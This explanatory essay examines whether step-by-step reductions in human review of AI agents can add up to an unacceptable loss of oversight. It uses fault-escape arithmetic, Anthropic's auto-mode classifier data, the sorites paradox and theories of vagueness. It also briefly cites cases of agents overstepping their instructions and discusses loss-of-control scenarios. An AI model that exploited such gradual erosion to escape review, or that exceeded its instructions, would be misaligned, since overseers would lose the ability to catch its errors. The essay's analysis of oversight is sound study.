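# Reducing human review of AI step by step: whether acceptable steps can add up to an unacceptable result

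## What human review of AI is and how it is reduced

Human review of AI is any check by a person on what an AI system does, before or after it takes effect. A clerk who reads an AI's draft letter before posting it is doing human review, and so is an auditor who goes through last month's automated loan decisions. Organisations often reduce this checking one decision at a time. A review step is a decision to reduce how much, how often or how closely people check the AI's work. Whoever approves a step usually compares the proposed arrangement with the current one. Every step in a series might pass that comparison, and the series might still end in an arrangement that nobody would have accepted at the start. People disagree about whether this is a real danger, a confusion about words, or sensible progress.

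### The forms of review

A company might let an AI agent change its billing software. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as reading and editing files, running commands and trying again when something breaks.

In the closest form of review, the agent pauses before any action that could have consequences and waits for a person to approve it. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of how developers build such systems, describes this as a common pattern. In a looser pattern, which the survey also describes as common, the agent asks only when it meets a risk signal, such as sensitive data, an operation that nobody can undo, or low confidence in its own answer. The billing agent could then rearrange an invoice without asking but would need approval to delete customer records. The choice of signals matters a lot, because a person never reviews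 an action that triggers none of them.

In a still looser form of review, a person checks a sample of changes, say one in ten, often after they have gone live. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) describes a version for security work in which an accountable person defines in advance a set of reversible, low-consequence actions. The AI acts freely within that set, and a supervisor can veto an action in real time and audits a sample later. Alternatively, a person watches a stream of the agent's activity and can interrupt it. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), which covers AI systems that act in the physical world, separates the power to pause or stop the system from the power to take over its controls. In the loosest form, a person reads a summary afterwards.

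Engineers and lawyers often summarize the forms of human involvement in AI with three labels. As Chiodo, Müller and colleagues explain in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), a human "in the loop" takes an active part in the system's work, a human "on the loop" supervises and intervenes only when necessary, and a system with the human "out of the loop" runs without direct human intervention.

Arrangements with the same label can differ in important ways. A person in the loop may only be able to say stop. In an example from Chiodo and colleagues, a route planner can show the driver one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or work out the journey with the driver from the beginning. Review also depends on what the reviewer sees and when. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a mistake in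 one low-level command. If the agent has already done something irreversible before it asks, the request is only a notification. The order from closest to loosest review is therefore only approximate.

Most workplaces mix these forms of review. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an exploratory study, found that developers using software agents set limits beforehand, planned jointly with the agent, monitored it as it ran and reviewed its output afterwards. Operators can also adjust the mix for each task and tool, so a reduction in review can be as small as one changed setting.

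### One step in an ordinary software team

In many software companies, developers propose changes to the product through pull requests. The author submits a set of edits, one or more colleagues read them and comment, the author revises, and the reviewers accept or reject the result. Accepted edits can then be merged into the shared code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) examines how AI affects this process, using 24 interviews and a survey of 2,590 developers at one large software company.

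At the billing company, the agent now writes the pull requests, and an engineer has to accept every one. A manager proposes reducing this review by one step, so that requests that change only the help pages and pass all the automated tests merge without an engineer's approval.

The manager has ordinary reasons to reduce review. The median developer in the survey by Newman and colleagues already spent 6 to 10 hours a week on it, and an agent can produce changes faster than people can read them. Review also delays finished work, which sits in a queue. One interviewee who could produce five pull requests a day complained of being held back by review comments and repeated builds. The agent may also have a good record, for example if its last two hundred changes to the help pages needed no correction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes guidance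 under which such a record is a proper ground for relaxing approval, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default".

Sometimes the complaint about human review is that it is done poorly. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that reviewers do worse when approval requests come too often or under time pressure. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave this reason in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) for changing how its programming agent, Claude Code, gets approval for commands. Claude Code previously asked users for permission before running many commands, and users approved 97% of the requests. Anthropic took this as a sign that many users were approving by reflex, though it granted that most of the commands were probably harmless, in which case a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. By default, an automated classifier, a program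 that sorts actions into permitted and blocked, now does the checking.

Other steps happen without announcement. Newman and colleagues heard from reviewers who now check only a few things within a change, sort their queue by risk, or decide that a request does not need their review. One interviewee said that "lots of people just rubber stamp" the requests, or approve them as a formality.

Software developers disagree about how far to reduce human review. Debian, which produces a free operating system, and OWASP, a software-security organisation, have guidelines that require human review of every pull request. The software company StrongDM instead told its AI agents that humans must not review the code.

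### What a single step can change

The manager's rule about help pages changes the share of work that people check. Another rule might keep that share the same but cut the time for each check, so that an engineer spends five minutes on a request instead of half an hour. A third might have another AI do the checking instead of the engineer. The company can also change what happens after a failed check, which might block the merge, send the work back to the agent, or only leave a warning that the agent's next edit hides.

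One step can do several of these things at once. Anthropic's new default replaced the user with a classifier and also changed what happens after a refusal. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the tool returns to manual approval. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a company where people reviewed a smaller share of the pull requests, commented on fewer of them, and left more of the checking to AI.

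This makes reductions hard to sum up in one figure. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) uses a review rate, the share of changes with at least one formal review by a human other than the author. This rate is useful, but a team that reads every line can have the same rate as a team that approves changes without reading them.

### Escaped faults and catch share

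An organisation mostly wants to know how many escaped faults there are, meaning serious errors by the AI that review fails to stop. The catch share is the fraction of the AI's serious errors that review does stop. If the billing agent makes 20 serious errors in a month and review stops 16, the catch share is 80% and there are four escaped faults. The catch share can fall while the number of escaped faults stays the same. If a better model made only 10 serious errors and review stopped six, the catch share would be 60%, but there would still be four escaped faults.

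Estimating a catch share requires known errors, and one way to get them is to plant them. For its new default, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. These are catch shares for one kind of planted error. The testers were not working on their own projects, where they would have had something to lose, and Anthropic, which published the comparison, also sells the tool.

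Replacing a human checker with an AI raises a further difficulty, because the new checker may be weak in the same places as the AI it checks. Ghanem writes the chance of an escaped fault as

P(escape) = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

Here b is the chance that the AI makes a serious error on a given task, and t is the chance that the checker misses the error if there is one. E is the average over all tasks, and Cov, the covariance, measures how much b and t rise and fall together. The formula assumes that, for a given task, whether the checker would miss an error does not depend on whether the AI makes one.

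Suppose the AI errs on 2% of tasks and the checker's miss rate averages 20% across tasks. If the two rates are unrelated, their covariance is zero and 0.4% of tasks end in an escaped fault. Now suppose half the tasks are hard. On those, the AI errs 4% of the time and the checker misses 40% of the errors, while on the easy half both rates are zero. The averages are the same as before, but 0.8% of tasks end in an escaped fault, and the catch share has dropped from 80% to 60%.

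This sort of overlap seems most likely between models that share training data. Ghanem cites measurements of correlated errors between models. He also makes the broader claim that such models fail together when they build, defend and test software, but he labels this a hypothesis. He doesn't assume that people are independent either, because a reviewer who reads the machine's verdict first tends to adopt its assumptions.

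### What to compare a new arrangement with

A catch share is hard to interpret without a baseline. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic reported that an earlier version of the classifier let through 17% of a small set of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. Anthropic called this a substantial improvement for a user who had switched off all permission checks, but "arguably a regression" for one who had been approving every action carefully.

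In a pairwise comparison, people judge a new arrangement only against the one it replaces. A fixed baseline is a reference point set in advance, and people judge every later arrangement against it. Either method needs a margin, which is how much worse than its reference point a new arrangement can be and still be accepted. The margin can be zero.

Suppose the billing company starts with a catch share of 80% and sets a margin of two percentage points. One step in reducing review lowers the catch share to 78%, and a later step lowers it to 76%. Under pairwise comparison, both steps pass because each lowers the catch share by two points. With the same margin but a fixed baseline of 80%, the first step passes and the second fails, because the total loss is four points.

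### The heap paradox and the four positions

Behind the worry about small steps stands an old puzzle, usually credited to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. In three lines:

- A million grains of sand make a heap.
- Taking one grain from a heap always leaves a heap.
- So a single grain makes a heap.

The sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for heap, is an argument that moves by many tiny steps from a clear case to its opposite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) gives three conditions for one: an ordered series, neighbours that differ only slightly, and a word that is true of the first item and false of the last. Arrangements for human review of AI can form such a series, from a person approving every action to a person occasionally glancing at a summary, where the word is "acceptable".

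The puzzle depends on its second line. In the case of review, that line becomes the tolerance premise, the claim that one small step can never turn an acceptable arrangement into an unacceptable one. Anyone who accepts this premise, and accepts that approval of every action is acceptable, must also accept the glance at a summary. The argument also works in reverse. If the glance is unacceptable, and one small extra check can never make an unacceptable arrangement acceptable, then approval of every action is unacceptable too. Most theorists of vagueness, who study words without sharp boundaries, think the argument is defective, but they disagree about where the defect lies.

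A slippery-slope argument is an objection to a first step on the ground that it will lead, or commit us, to a bad later one. The heap paradox depends on a word having no sharp boundary, not on such a prediction or commitment.

Four positions on reducing human review follow from these ideas. The first is that the steps can add up to a local-comparison trap, in which people accept a whole series because each step is acceptable compared with the arrangement before it, even though the end would be unacceptable compared with the start. Critics reply that this argument is a fallacy, a version of the sorites or the slippery slope. Defenders of current practice say that a proposal should be compared with the organisation's present arrangement. Advocates of a fixed baseline want every step, however small, judged against a reference point that stays the same.

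## The argument that acceptable steps add up to an unacceptable end

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes people losing control of AI through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves time or money. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) has a similar picture for humanity as a whole, in which many local and often rational delegations accumulate. Neither description explains by itself why sensible decisions should add up to a bad result, and most sensible decisions don't. The explanation has to come from how people judge the steps, so the strongest form of the argument includes the method of judging among its premises:

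1. Full review of the AI's work is acceptable, and an arrangement in which nobody reviews anything is not.
2. A series of review steps leads from full review to no review.
3. The organisation approves a step whenever the new arrangement passes a pairwise comparison with the current one.
4. Every step in the series passes that comparison.
5. Once the organisation has approved a step, it uses the new arrangement as the reference for the next comparison.
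6. Someone keeps proposing steps.

It follows that the organisation ends up with no review, having followed its own rule at every decision.

This conclusion is about the rule and doesn't imply that the first step, or any other single step, is wrong. Someone can accept the argument and still think it reasonable to let changes to the help pages merge without an engineer's approval. The argument also doesn't depend on anyone being careless or dishonest. A person who thinks the savings would justify having no review at all will reject the first premise, so the argument gives them no reason to accept its conclusion.

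The premise that each step is acceptable needs the most support. People give two different reasons for it and often treat them as one.

### The verbal version

One reason depends on the word "acceptable". Suppose a company lowers the share of changes that an engineer reads from 100% to zero, a tenth of a percentage point at a time. If reading 100% is acceptable, then so is reading 99.9%, and if 99.9% is acceptable, then so is 99.8%. A thousand such inferences lead to the conclusion that reading none of the changes is acceptable.

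Each sentence applies the tolerance premise, whose name comes from the philosopher Crispin Wright. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a word is tolerant if it still applies after very small changes in whatever decides its use. "Acceptable" seems to be tolerant, since it would be odd to call a company prudent for reading 73.4% of its changes and negligent for reading 73.3%.

Philosophers also discuss an informal variant, the forced march, in which a speaker goes through the series and has to give a verdict at every point. A manager who receives a new proposal to reduce review every quarter is in a similar position. To refuse one, the manager has to explain why this reduction is too much when last quarter's, which was the same size, was fine.

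The verbal version has a flaw as a warning, though. By ordinary logic, the tolerance premise can't be true if full review is acceptable and having no review is not, because applying it a thousand times leads from one to the other. So anyone who gives the warning has to believe that the premise is false. They can claim at most that managers will act as if it were true. That prediction might be right, but the logic of the word "acceptable" doesn't support it.

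### The measured version

The other reason to think that every step will pass is that the company allows each one to cause a small, real loss, then resets the reference point. This reason doesn't depend on a vague word.

Suppose an AI makes 10,000 changes a month and 1% of them, or 100, are seriously faulty. Full review stops 90 of these, so 10 escape. The company's rule is that a step may lead to at most 20% more escaped faults than the arrangement before it. If every step uses up the whole margin, the number of escaped faults a month after n steps is

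10 × 1.2ⁿ

| Steps taken | Escaped faults a month | Rise on the previous arrangement | Rise on the original 10 | Catch share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | – | – | 90% |
| 1 | 12 | 20% | 20% | 88% |
| 2 | 14 | 20% | 44% | 86% |
| 4 | 21 | 20% | 107% | 79% |
| 8 | 43 | 20% | 330% | 57% |
| 10 | 62 | 20% | 519% | 38% |
| 12 | 89 | 20% | 792% | 11% |
| 13 | 100 | 12% | 900% | 0% |

The thirteenth step abolishes review, so all 100 of the AI's faults now escape. That is only 12% more than the 89 that escaped before, and the company could have approved an increase to 107, so the step passes.

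With the same 20% margin and a fixed baseline, the series would have ended after the first step. The limit would be 12, which is 20% above the original 10. The first step takes the company exactly to that limit, and the second fails because it would take the company to 14.

The proportional margin makes the later losses bigger. The first step adds two escaped faults a month and the twelfth adds about 15. But the series would reach the same end without this compounding. If the rule allowed two extra faults per step, however many were already escaping, the company would get to 100 after 45 steps. A stricter percentage only delays the end as well. With a margin m, the number of steps from 10 escaped faults to 100 is

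ln(10) / ln(1 + m)

rounded up to a whole number. That gives 13 steps for a margin of 20%, 25 for 10% and 48 for 5%.

The argument works even when the boundaries are exact. The company can say precisely which steps pass, and it could also say where the result becomes unacceptable. If it had promised its customers no more than 20 escaped faults a month, the fourth step would break that promise. The steps can also be larger than in the verbal version, which works only with differences too small for anyone to object to. Many people would call a 20% rise in serious errors substantial.

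Researchers who study updates to AI systems have recently written down the same arithmetic. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, considers agents that rewrite their own instructions, memory or tools. Under his rule, an update has to improve on the current version in at least one respect, but for capabilities that the operator wants to protect, the comparison is with a fixed reference version. If the operator later wants a new reference, it first has to pass a "bridge test" against the old one. Lonkar proves that after K such replacements the agent's score on a protected capability satisfies

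current score − original score ≥ −(ε + ρ₀ + ρ₁ + … + ρ_{K−1})

Here ε is the loss the operator tolerates relative to the latest reference, and each ρ is the loss tolerated at one replacement. The guarantee has a small, preset chance of statistical error, and it holds only if the operator uses the same measure and mix of tasks throughout.

If the score is the catch share and every tolerance is two percentage points, the permitted loss after ten replacements of the reference is 22 points, enough to take the catch share from 90% to 68%. An organisation that relies on pairwise comparison alone in effect replaces its reference at every step, so its permitted loss grows with every decision.

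*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) argues that when a company replaces its AI model several times, the final model can be far worse than the original, even if each replacement is only slightly worse than the last and within the tolerance.

Neither work documents such a decline. Lonkar's only experiment is a statistical simulation with no real agent, and the experiments on model upgrades cover one upgrade at a time. The two works show how much loss a rule permits, but an organisation may never lose that much.

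### Why each loss is hard to see

Even if the company in the example counted every escaped fault perfectly, it would still approve all thirteen steps. In practice, counts also vary by chance from month to month, so a loss can be hard to see even for someone looking for it.

The Poisson distribution is a common model for counts of rare, independent events, and its variance equals its average. The variance of the difference between two months' counts is the sum of their variances. The standard deviation of that difference, which measures how much it typically varies by chance, is therefore the square root of the sum of the two averages.

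The first step raises the average from 10 escaped faults a month to 12, and the standard deviation of the difference between the two months is √(10 + 12), or about 4.7. The increase of two is less than half a standard deviation, so more than a third of the time, the month after the step would show no more escaped faults than the month before it. Between the start and the tenth step, the average rises from 10 to 62, and the standard deviation of the difference is √(10 + 62), or about 8.5. The increase of 52 is roughly six standard deviations, so anyone who compared the two numbers could rule out chance.

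More data would help, but the company would need 22 months of counts from before the step and another 22 from after it. With that much data, the difference between 10 and 12 would reach two standard deviations, a common rough threshold for taking a difference seriously. A company that takes a step every quarter never has 22 months between steps.

The later steps add more escaped faults but are not much easier to detect, because larger counts also vary more. The twelfth step adds about 15 escaped faults, or 1.2 standard deviations, and abolishing the remaining review adds 11, or 0.8 standard deviations.

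All of this holds only if every escaped fault is eventually found. If only half are found, the company compares averages of 5 and 6, and the difference shrinks to 0.3 standard deviations. Review is also one of the main ways a company learns that its AI makes mistakes. Engineers caught 90 faults a month at the start and catch 38 after ten steps. If nobody counts the escaped faults, this drop looks the same as it would if the AI had become more reliable.

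The company could put the burden of proof on the person proposing the step. Under Lonkar's rule for agents, the operator keeps the current version unless the data show that any loss lies within the margin, so inconclusive results count against the change. This would slow the series considerably, since only steps with a true loss well inside the margin would be likely to pass. But if the reference moves to the new version after each step, those smaller losses still add up.

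### Luce's cups of coffee

Luce (1956) worked out the general structure of this problem for preferences in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*. Economists had usually assumed that indifference is transitive, meaning that if you are indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, you must be indifferent between A and C. Luce objected that people can't discriminate between values finely enough for this to hold.

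*Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic* (Suzuki 2010) quotes an example about someone who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. There are 401 cups. The first contains one cube's weight of sugar, and each cup after it contains a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, so the last contains five. The drinker can't taste the difference between any cup and the next, and is indifferent between them, but still prefers the first cup to the last.

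Luce called the kind of ordering that allows for this a semiorder. Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes later proved that, for a finite set of options, a semiorder is exactly what results from a simple threshold rule:

x is preferred to y if and only if u(x) > u(y) + δ

Here u is the value of an option, and neither of two options is preferred if their values differ by δ or less.

Suppose a manager notices a rise in escaped faults only if it is greater than five a month. The manager won't notice a rise from 10 to 14, or from 14 to 18, but would notice a rise from 10 to 18. If B is noticeably worse than A, and C is noticeably worse than B, then C must be noticeably worse than A, because it has over ten more faults a month. But if no step is noticeably worse than the one before, the manager can conclude almost nothing about how much worse the last step is than the first.

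The company's 20% rule works in the same way as the drinker's threshold, although it is a policy rather than a limit of taste. Let u be minus the logarithm of the number of escaped faults, and let δ be the logarithm of 1.2. The company then rejects a new arrangement only if its u is more than δ below the current one's. Full review and no review differ by 12.6δ in u, so the series takes thirteen steps.

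The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), however, reports a strong tradition, especially in economics, that treats full transitivity as a requirement of rationality. On that view, the coffee drinker is only failing to detect small differences. This may well be correct, but it doesn't help the company, because its comparisons miss small differences in the same way.

The amounts of sugar pose no puzzle, since the last cup contains five times as much as the first. *Intransitivity and Vagueness* illustrates this with a robot that measures the sweetness of coffee. If the robot's sensor rounded down to the nearest ten grains, it would give the same reading for cups with 0 to 9 grains but a different one for a cup with 10, and the chain of indistinguishable cups would break there. A noisy sensor can give readings one unit apart for two identical cups, and also for two cups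 that differ by a grain, so the robot can't reliably tell neighbouring cups apart anywhere in the series. *Intransitivity and Vagueness* proposes that "perceived as sweeter" is a relation between tastings, each by a taster in a particular state, rather than between amounts of sugar.

As with the sugar, 62 escaped faults are more than 10 even if no one noticed the increase along the way. The problem comes from comparing each step only with the one before, and a company that has kept its records from the start can correct it by comparing the first step with the last.

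In the coffee example, the drinker gains nothing by moving on to the next cup, but a manager who reduces review gets back engineers' time. The philosopher Warren Quinn's thought experiment about a "self-torturer" includes this kind of gain. A person wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000, each negligibly more painful than the last. Once a week, the person may turn it up one setting and receive $10,000, but may never turn it down. Eventually the pain is so bad that the person would gladly give back all the money to return to zero.

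*Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World* (2015) presents a result by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng that covers such cases. When people perceive a single criterion coarsely, A can seem as good as B and B as good as C, even though C is clearly better than A. When two criteria matter and the smallest noticeable differences on them aren't equally important, preferences can form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. A company that notices every hour saved but not two extra faults a month could therefore prefer each looser arrangement to the one before it, yet prefer the original to the last. Unlike the self-torturer, it could usually go back, though by then it may have given its reviewers other work.

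### What the measured version needs

The argument requires the changes to run mostly in one direction. A margin is the most that a step may lose, and many steps will lose less. If thirteen steps raised escaped faults by an average of 5% each, the company would end with 19 a month instead of 100. Improvements also cancel losses. If eight steps each raised the number by a fifth and four others each cut it by a sixth, the total after twelve steps would be 21 instead of 89. The number also falls if the AI makes fewer errors.

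*Superintelligence Strategy* gives a reason to expect losses of review to outweigh gains. Firms that keep people involved in decisions fall behind competitors that hand those decisions to AI, so commercial pressure keeps favouring less review. But people may replace one form of review with another. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites measurements by Anthropic in which experienced users of AI agents approved actions automatically more often, but also interrupted the agents more often. Counting only approvals would show a loss of review there, even though the number of faults that escaped review might not have risen.

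The argument also requires the reference to move, so that each step is compared with the one before it. This is often standard practice in software. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) describes canary tests, in which engineers run a proposed release alongside a copy of the previous version and look for any deterioration. This works well for catching a sudden fault but poorly for catching a slow decline, because the previous version has already declined too. Statisticians worry about the same pattern in drug trials that compare each new drug with the last one approved.

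A reference can also move without anyone writing a rule to reset it. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, describe how this happened before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986. Engineers had seen erosion in the rubber seals of the booster rockets on earlier flights. Each safe return made the next approval easier, until those who urged caution had to prove that a launch was unsafe. During the development of the Boeing 737 MAX, engineers repeatedly expanded the authority of a flight-control system that could push the aircraft's nose down, and an assessment found each change acceptable. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019.

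Barkett and colleagues argue that AI developers are doing something similar, because each generation of systems they release without catastrophe loosens the implicit standard for the next. The historical cases are good evidence that a standard can drift in this way but, as Barkett and colleagues acknowledge, they don't show how often this happens. The researchers chose disasters that investigators had documented unusually well, so organisations that drifted and then corrected themselves would not appear in the sample.

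Even when losses are one-way and the reference moves, the series continues only if nobody separately checks the total. The company could keep its 20% rule for single steps and add a ceiling of 20 escaped faults a month. The series would then stop after the third step, at 17 faults a month. The company could also set a cumulative budget, one of the remedies listed in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, and subtract each step's loss from it until nothing is left.

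A company can prevent acceptable steps from adding up to an unacceptable result if it keeps a record of where it started and gives someone the authority to refuse a step because of the total. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* points out that humanity as a whole has no defined centre of authority and no explicit objectives. If thousands of organisations each hand over a little more to AI, each can stay within its own limit while nobody has the authority to refuse the combined change.

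## What theories of vagueness say about the missing boundary

If the tolerance premise is false, some step between full review and no review turns an adequate arrangement into an inadequate one. The verbal version of the argument does not explain why nobody can point to that step. Philosophers have several explanations, and they lead to different advice for someone who has to approve the next reduction.

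To compare the explanations, suppose a company's engineers read every change its AI makes, and the company then reduces the share they read to zero in thirteen equal steps of about eight percentage points. Call the arrangement after k steps arrangement k, and call it adequate if the AI's work is adequately reviewed under it. The sorites argument then has a first premise, that arrangement 0 is adequate, and thirteen "if" premises, from "if arrangement 0 is adequate, so is arrangement 1" to "if arrangement 12 is adequate, so is arrangement 13." Each "if" premise is an instance of the tolerance premise. Smaller steps would make the "if" premises more tempting but wouldn't change the logic.

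Graff, who later published under the name Fara, points out in *The Phenomena of Vagueness* (1997) that giving up the tolerance premise doesn't solve the puzzle. *Shifting Sands* (2000) divides what remains into three questions. If the premise is false, does the word have a sharp boundary? Why can't anyone say which instance of the premise is false? Why did the premise seem true?

### A boundary that nobody can find

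Epistemicists answer yes to the first question. They think vague words have sharp boundaries but that people cannot know where these lie. Timothy Williamson's book *Vagueness* (1994) is the best-known defence. On this view, exactly one of the thirteen instances is false. For example, arrangement 6 might be adequate and arrangement 7 inadequate, but nobody could find this out.

This lets epistemicists keep bivalence, which Williamson (2016) describes as the traditional assumption that every statement is either true or false. But they must also explain how a word like "adequate" could acquire such an exact boundary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Williamson answers that people's use of a word fixes its boundary in a way too complicated for anyone to work out. If usage changes, the boundary may move, which could matter a lot for review. If most software companies began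 to describe reading one change in ten as adequate, the word might eventually come to cover that practice, even though it would let through just as many faults as before.

Williamson explains our ignorance of the boundary by comparing it with other inexact knowledge. A spectator in a crowded stadium can know that thousands of people are there without knowing how many. Similarly, a manager can know that an arrangement is adequate only if very similar arrangements are adequate too. Otherwise the manager is right by luck. So, for small enough steps:

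If the manager **knows** that arrangement k is adequate, then arrangement k + 1 is adequate.

This resembles the tolerance premise, but the manager can't apply it repeatedly. If the manager knows that arrangement 4 is adequate, then arrangement 5 is adequate too. But it doesn't follow that the manager knows arrangement 5 is adequate, so the manager can't use the same reasoning to justify moving to arrangement 6 without fresh evidence.

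A workable policy that follows from this is for the manager to approve a small step only while knowing that the current arrangement is adequate. A company that followed this policy would never reach an inadequate arrangement. But a manager can feel just as sure without knowing, and would then keep approving steps past the point where the policy requires stopping.

Even epistemicists grant that their view is hard to believe. Critics also ask how usage could settle a borderline case, where speakers are as reluctant to call someone "thin" as "not thin". Williamson replies that a statement is false whenever it isn't true, so it is false if usage supports neither side more than the other. This default is a poor guide to policy on review because it depends so much on the choice of word. A borderline arrangement would count as not "adequate" but also as not "too lax", so whether the company accepted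 it would depend on which question it asked.

Graff has a different complaint, that epistemicism explains why we can't find the boundary but not why we were so inclined to believe, of each point in the series, that the boundary wasn't there.

### A boundary in no particular place

Supervaluationists think a vague word has an incomplete meaning, which people could complete in several acceptable ways. *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (Fine 1975) presents a version in which a statement is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words completely precise, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither.

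Suppose there are five acceptable ways to make "adequate" precise, and they put the last adequate arrangement at 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 respectively. Step 6 is the move from arrangement 5 to arrangement 6.

| Claim | Ways of being precise on which it holds | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Arrangement 3 is adequate | 5 of 5 | True |
| Arrangement 6 is adequate | 3 of 5 | Neither |
| Step 6 crosses the line | 1 of 5 | Neither |
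| Some step crosses the line | 5 of 5 | True |
| No step crosses the line | 0 of 5 | False |
| Arrangement 7 is adequate and arrangement 6 isn't | 0 of 5 | False |

The tolerance premise amounts to saying that no step crosses the line, so it is false, even though no single instance of it is false. That would explain why nobody can find an instance that fails.

The last row shows what Fine considers a main advantage of his account. He describes a blob of colour on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are each neither true nor false, but "the blob is pink and red" is false, because no way of making the words precise allows the blob to be both. Fine argues that theories can't get this right if they work out the status of a compound sentence from the status of its parts.

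Steps 5 to 9 together lead from arrangement 4, which is adequate on all five ways of making "adequate" precise, to arrangement 9, which is adequate on none. If someone proposed these steps as one package, a manager could truly say that it would make review inadequate, but couldn't truly say this of any single step. A company that refuses only steps that definitely cross the line would therefore approve all five if they were proposed one at a time.

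The usual objection to supervaluationism is that it makes little sense to say that some step crosses the line if this isn't true of any particular step. Supervaluationists reply that a sharp boundary would require a particular step that can truly be said to cross the line, and there isn't one. Graff thinks that when a claim like "some step crosses the line" is true, people rightly expect the question "which one?" to have an answer. She sees no reason to give that expectation less weight than the intuitions Fine wants to save.

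Philosophers also disagree about why the tolerance premise is tempting. Fine suggests that it is tempting partly because the point where it fails is arbitrary, as with the straw that breaks the camel's back. Graff answers that arbitrariness doesn't usually mislead us. If someone keeps tugging your ear, you will eventually get angry. Which tug does it is somewhat arbitrary, but nobody concludes that one more tug can never make you angry.

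A further problem is that the list of acceptable ways to be precise is itself vague. Someone might reasonably add one that puts the last adequate arrangement at 3. Fine later switched to treating vagueness as a feature of a whole range of cases rather than of any single case.

### Shortfalls that add up

Degree theorists say a statement can be partly true. In Dorothy Edgington's version, it can instead be more or less close to clearly true. She calls this closeness the statement's verity and measures it from 0 to 1. Keefe (2021), in *Prefaces, Sorites and Guides to Reasoning*, explains how the theory handles a long sorites argument, though she thinks it fails.

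Verities behave like probabilities. In a valid argument, the amount by which the conclusion falls short of 1 can't be greater than the sum of the amounts by which the premises do. Suppose the verity of "arrangement k is adequate" falls evenly over the series:

verity of "arrangement k is adequate" = 1 − k/13

Read each "if" premise as denying that arrangement k is adequate while arrangement k + 1 isn't. Anything that makes arrangement k + 1 adequate also makes arrangement k adequate, because arrangement k has more review. The verity of the combination that the premise denies is therefore the difference between the two:

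(1 − k/13) − (1 − (k + 1)/13) = 1/13

Each of the thirteen "if" premises then has a verity of 12/13, or about 0.92, which is only 1/13 short of 1, so they all look nearly true. The first premise, about full review, has a verity of 1. After four steps the shortfalls add up to 4/13, and the verity of "adequate" is 0.69. After thirteen steps they add up to 1, and the verity is 0. The reasoning is valid throughout, but a long chain of it can lead from nearly true premises to a false conclusion.

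Keefe compares this with a careful author who believes every sentence in her book but admits in the preface that there must be a mistake somewhere. A manager could be almost sure that each of the thirteen approvals was right and still be certain that the series was a mistake. To know how far to trust the next approval, the manager would have to know how many steps the company had already taken.

*True, Truer, Truest* sets out the simpler rules of a more common kind of degree theory. This kind also gives each of the thirteen premises a value of 12/13. But it gives "A and B" the lower of their two values, so "arrangement 7 is adequate and arrangement 6 isn't" comes out at 6/13, or nearly half true. That result is absurd, since arrangement 6 has more review, and Edgington's theory correctly gives the statement a value of 0.

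Keefe's main objection to Edgington's theory concerns the general premise that a cut this small never makes an adequate arrangement inadequate. The theory gives this premise a verity of 0, so it can't explain why people find the premise convincing by saying that it is nearly true. Edgington treats the version of the argument with a separate premise for each step as the basic one. Keefe doubts that this describes what people believe, because nobody thinks about each step separately and then generalises. On Keefe's account, people start from the general idea that such a small difference can't matter, and accept the premise for each step because of it.

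This objection seems right, and it matters for approvals because managers probably reason the same way. Keefe adds that how strongly we believe a complicated statement is often a bad guide to its verity. A manager may be confident that small cuts are harmless when that claim is clearly false.

The numbers also need a defence, because the drop of 1/13 per step comes only from assuming an even decline. Decock and Douven (2017) note that Edgington doesn't explain where verities come from or why they should behave like probabilities. They try to fill this gap by appealing to how our concepts relate to each other.

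### A boundary that moves when people compare

Graff starts by asking why the tolerance premise seems true, a question she thinks epistemicists and supervaluationists neglect. In her view, calling a car expensive means saying that it costs significantly more than is typical, and what counts as significant depends on people's interests.

One of those interests is avoiding wasted effort. If a few grains of coffee fall from the scoop while you are making a pot, it isn't worth the trouble to replace them. Graff calls two amounts "the same for present purposes" when telling them apart takes more effort than it is worth. That effort is needed only when both are live options. Graff concludes that "the boundary can never be where we are looking," because two very similar things count as alike while someone is actively comparing them. The boundary must then fall between things nobody is comparing.

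She imagines an art collector who keeps paintings with only red pigments in one room and paintings with only orange pigments in another. Someone gives the collector a painted spectrum from red to orange. If the collector cuts it without thinking, she can hang the halves in separate rooms and describe both rooms truthfully. But she will find, if she deliberates, that the colours on either side of any possible cut are too similar to separate.

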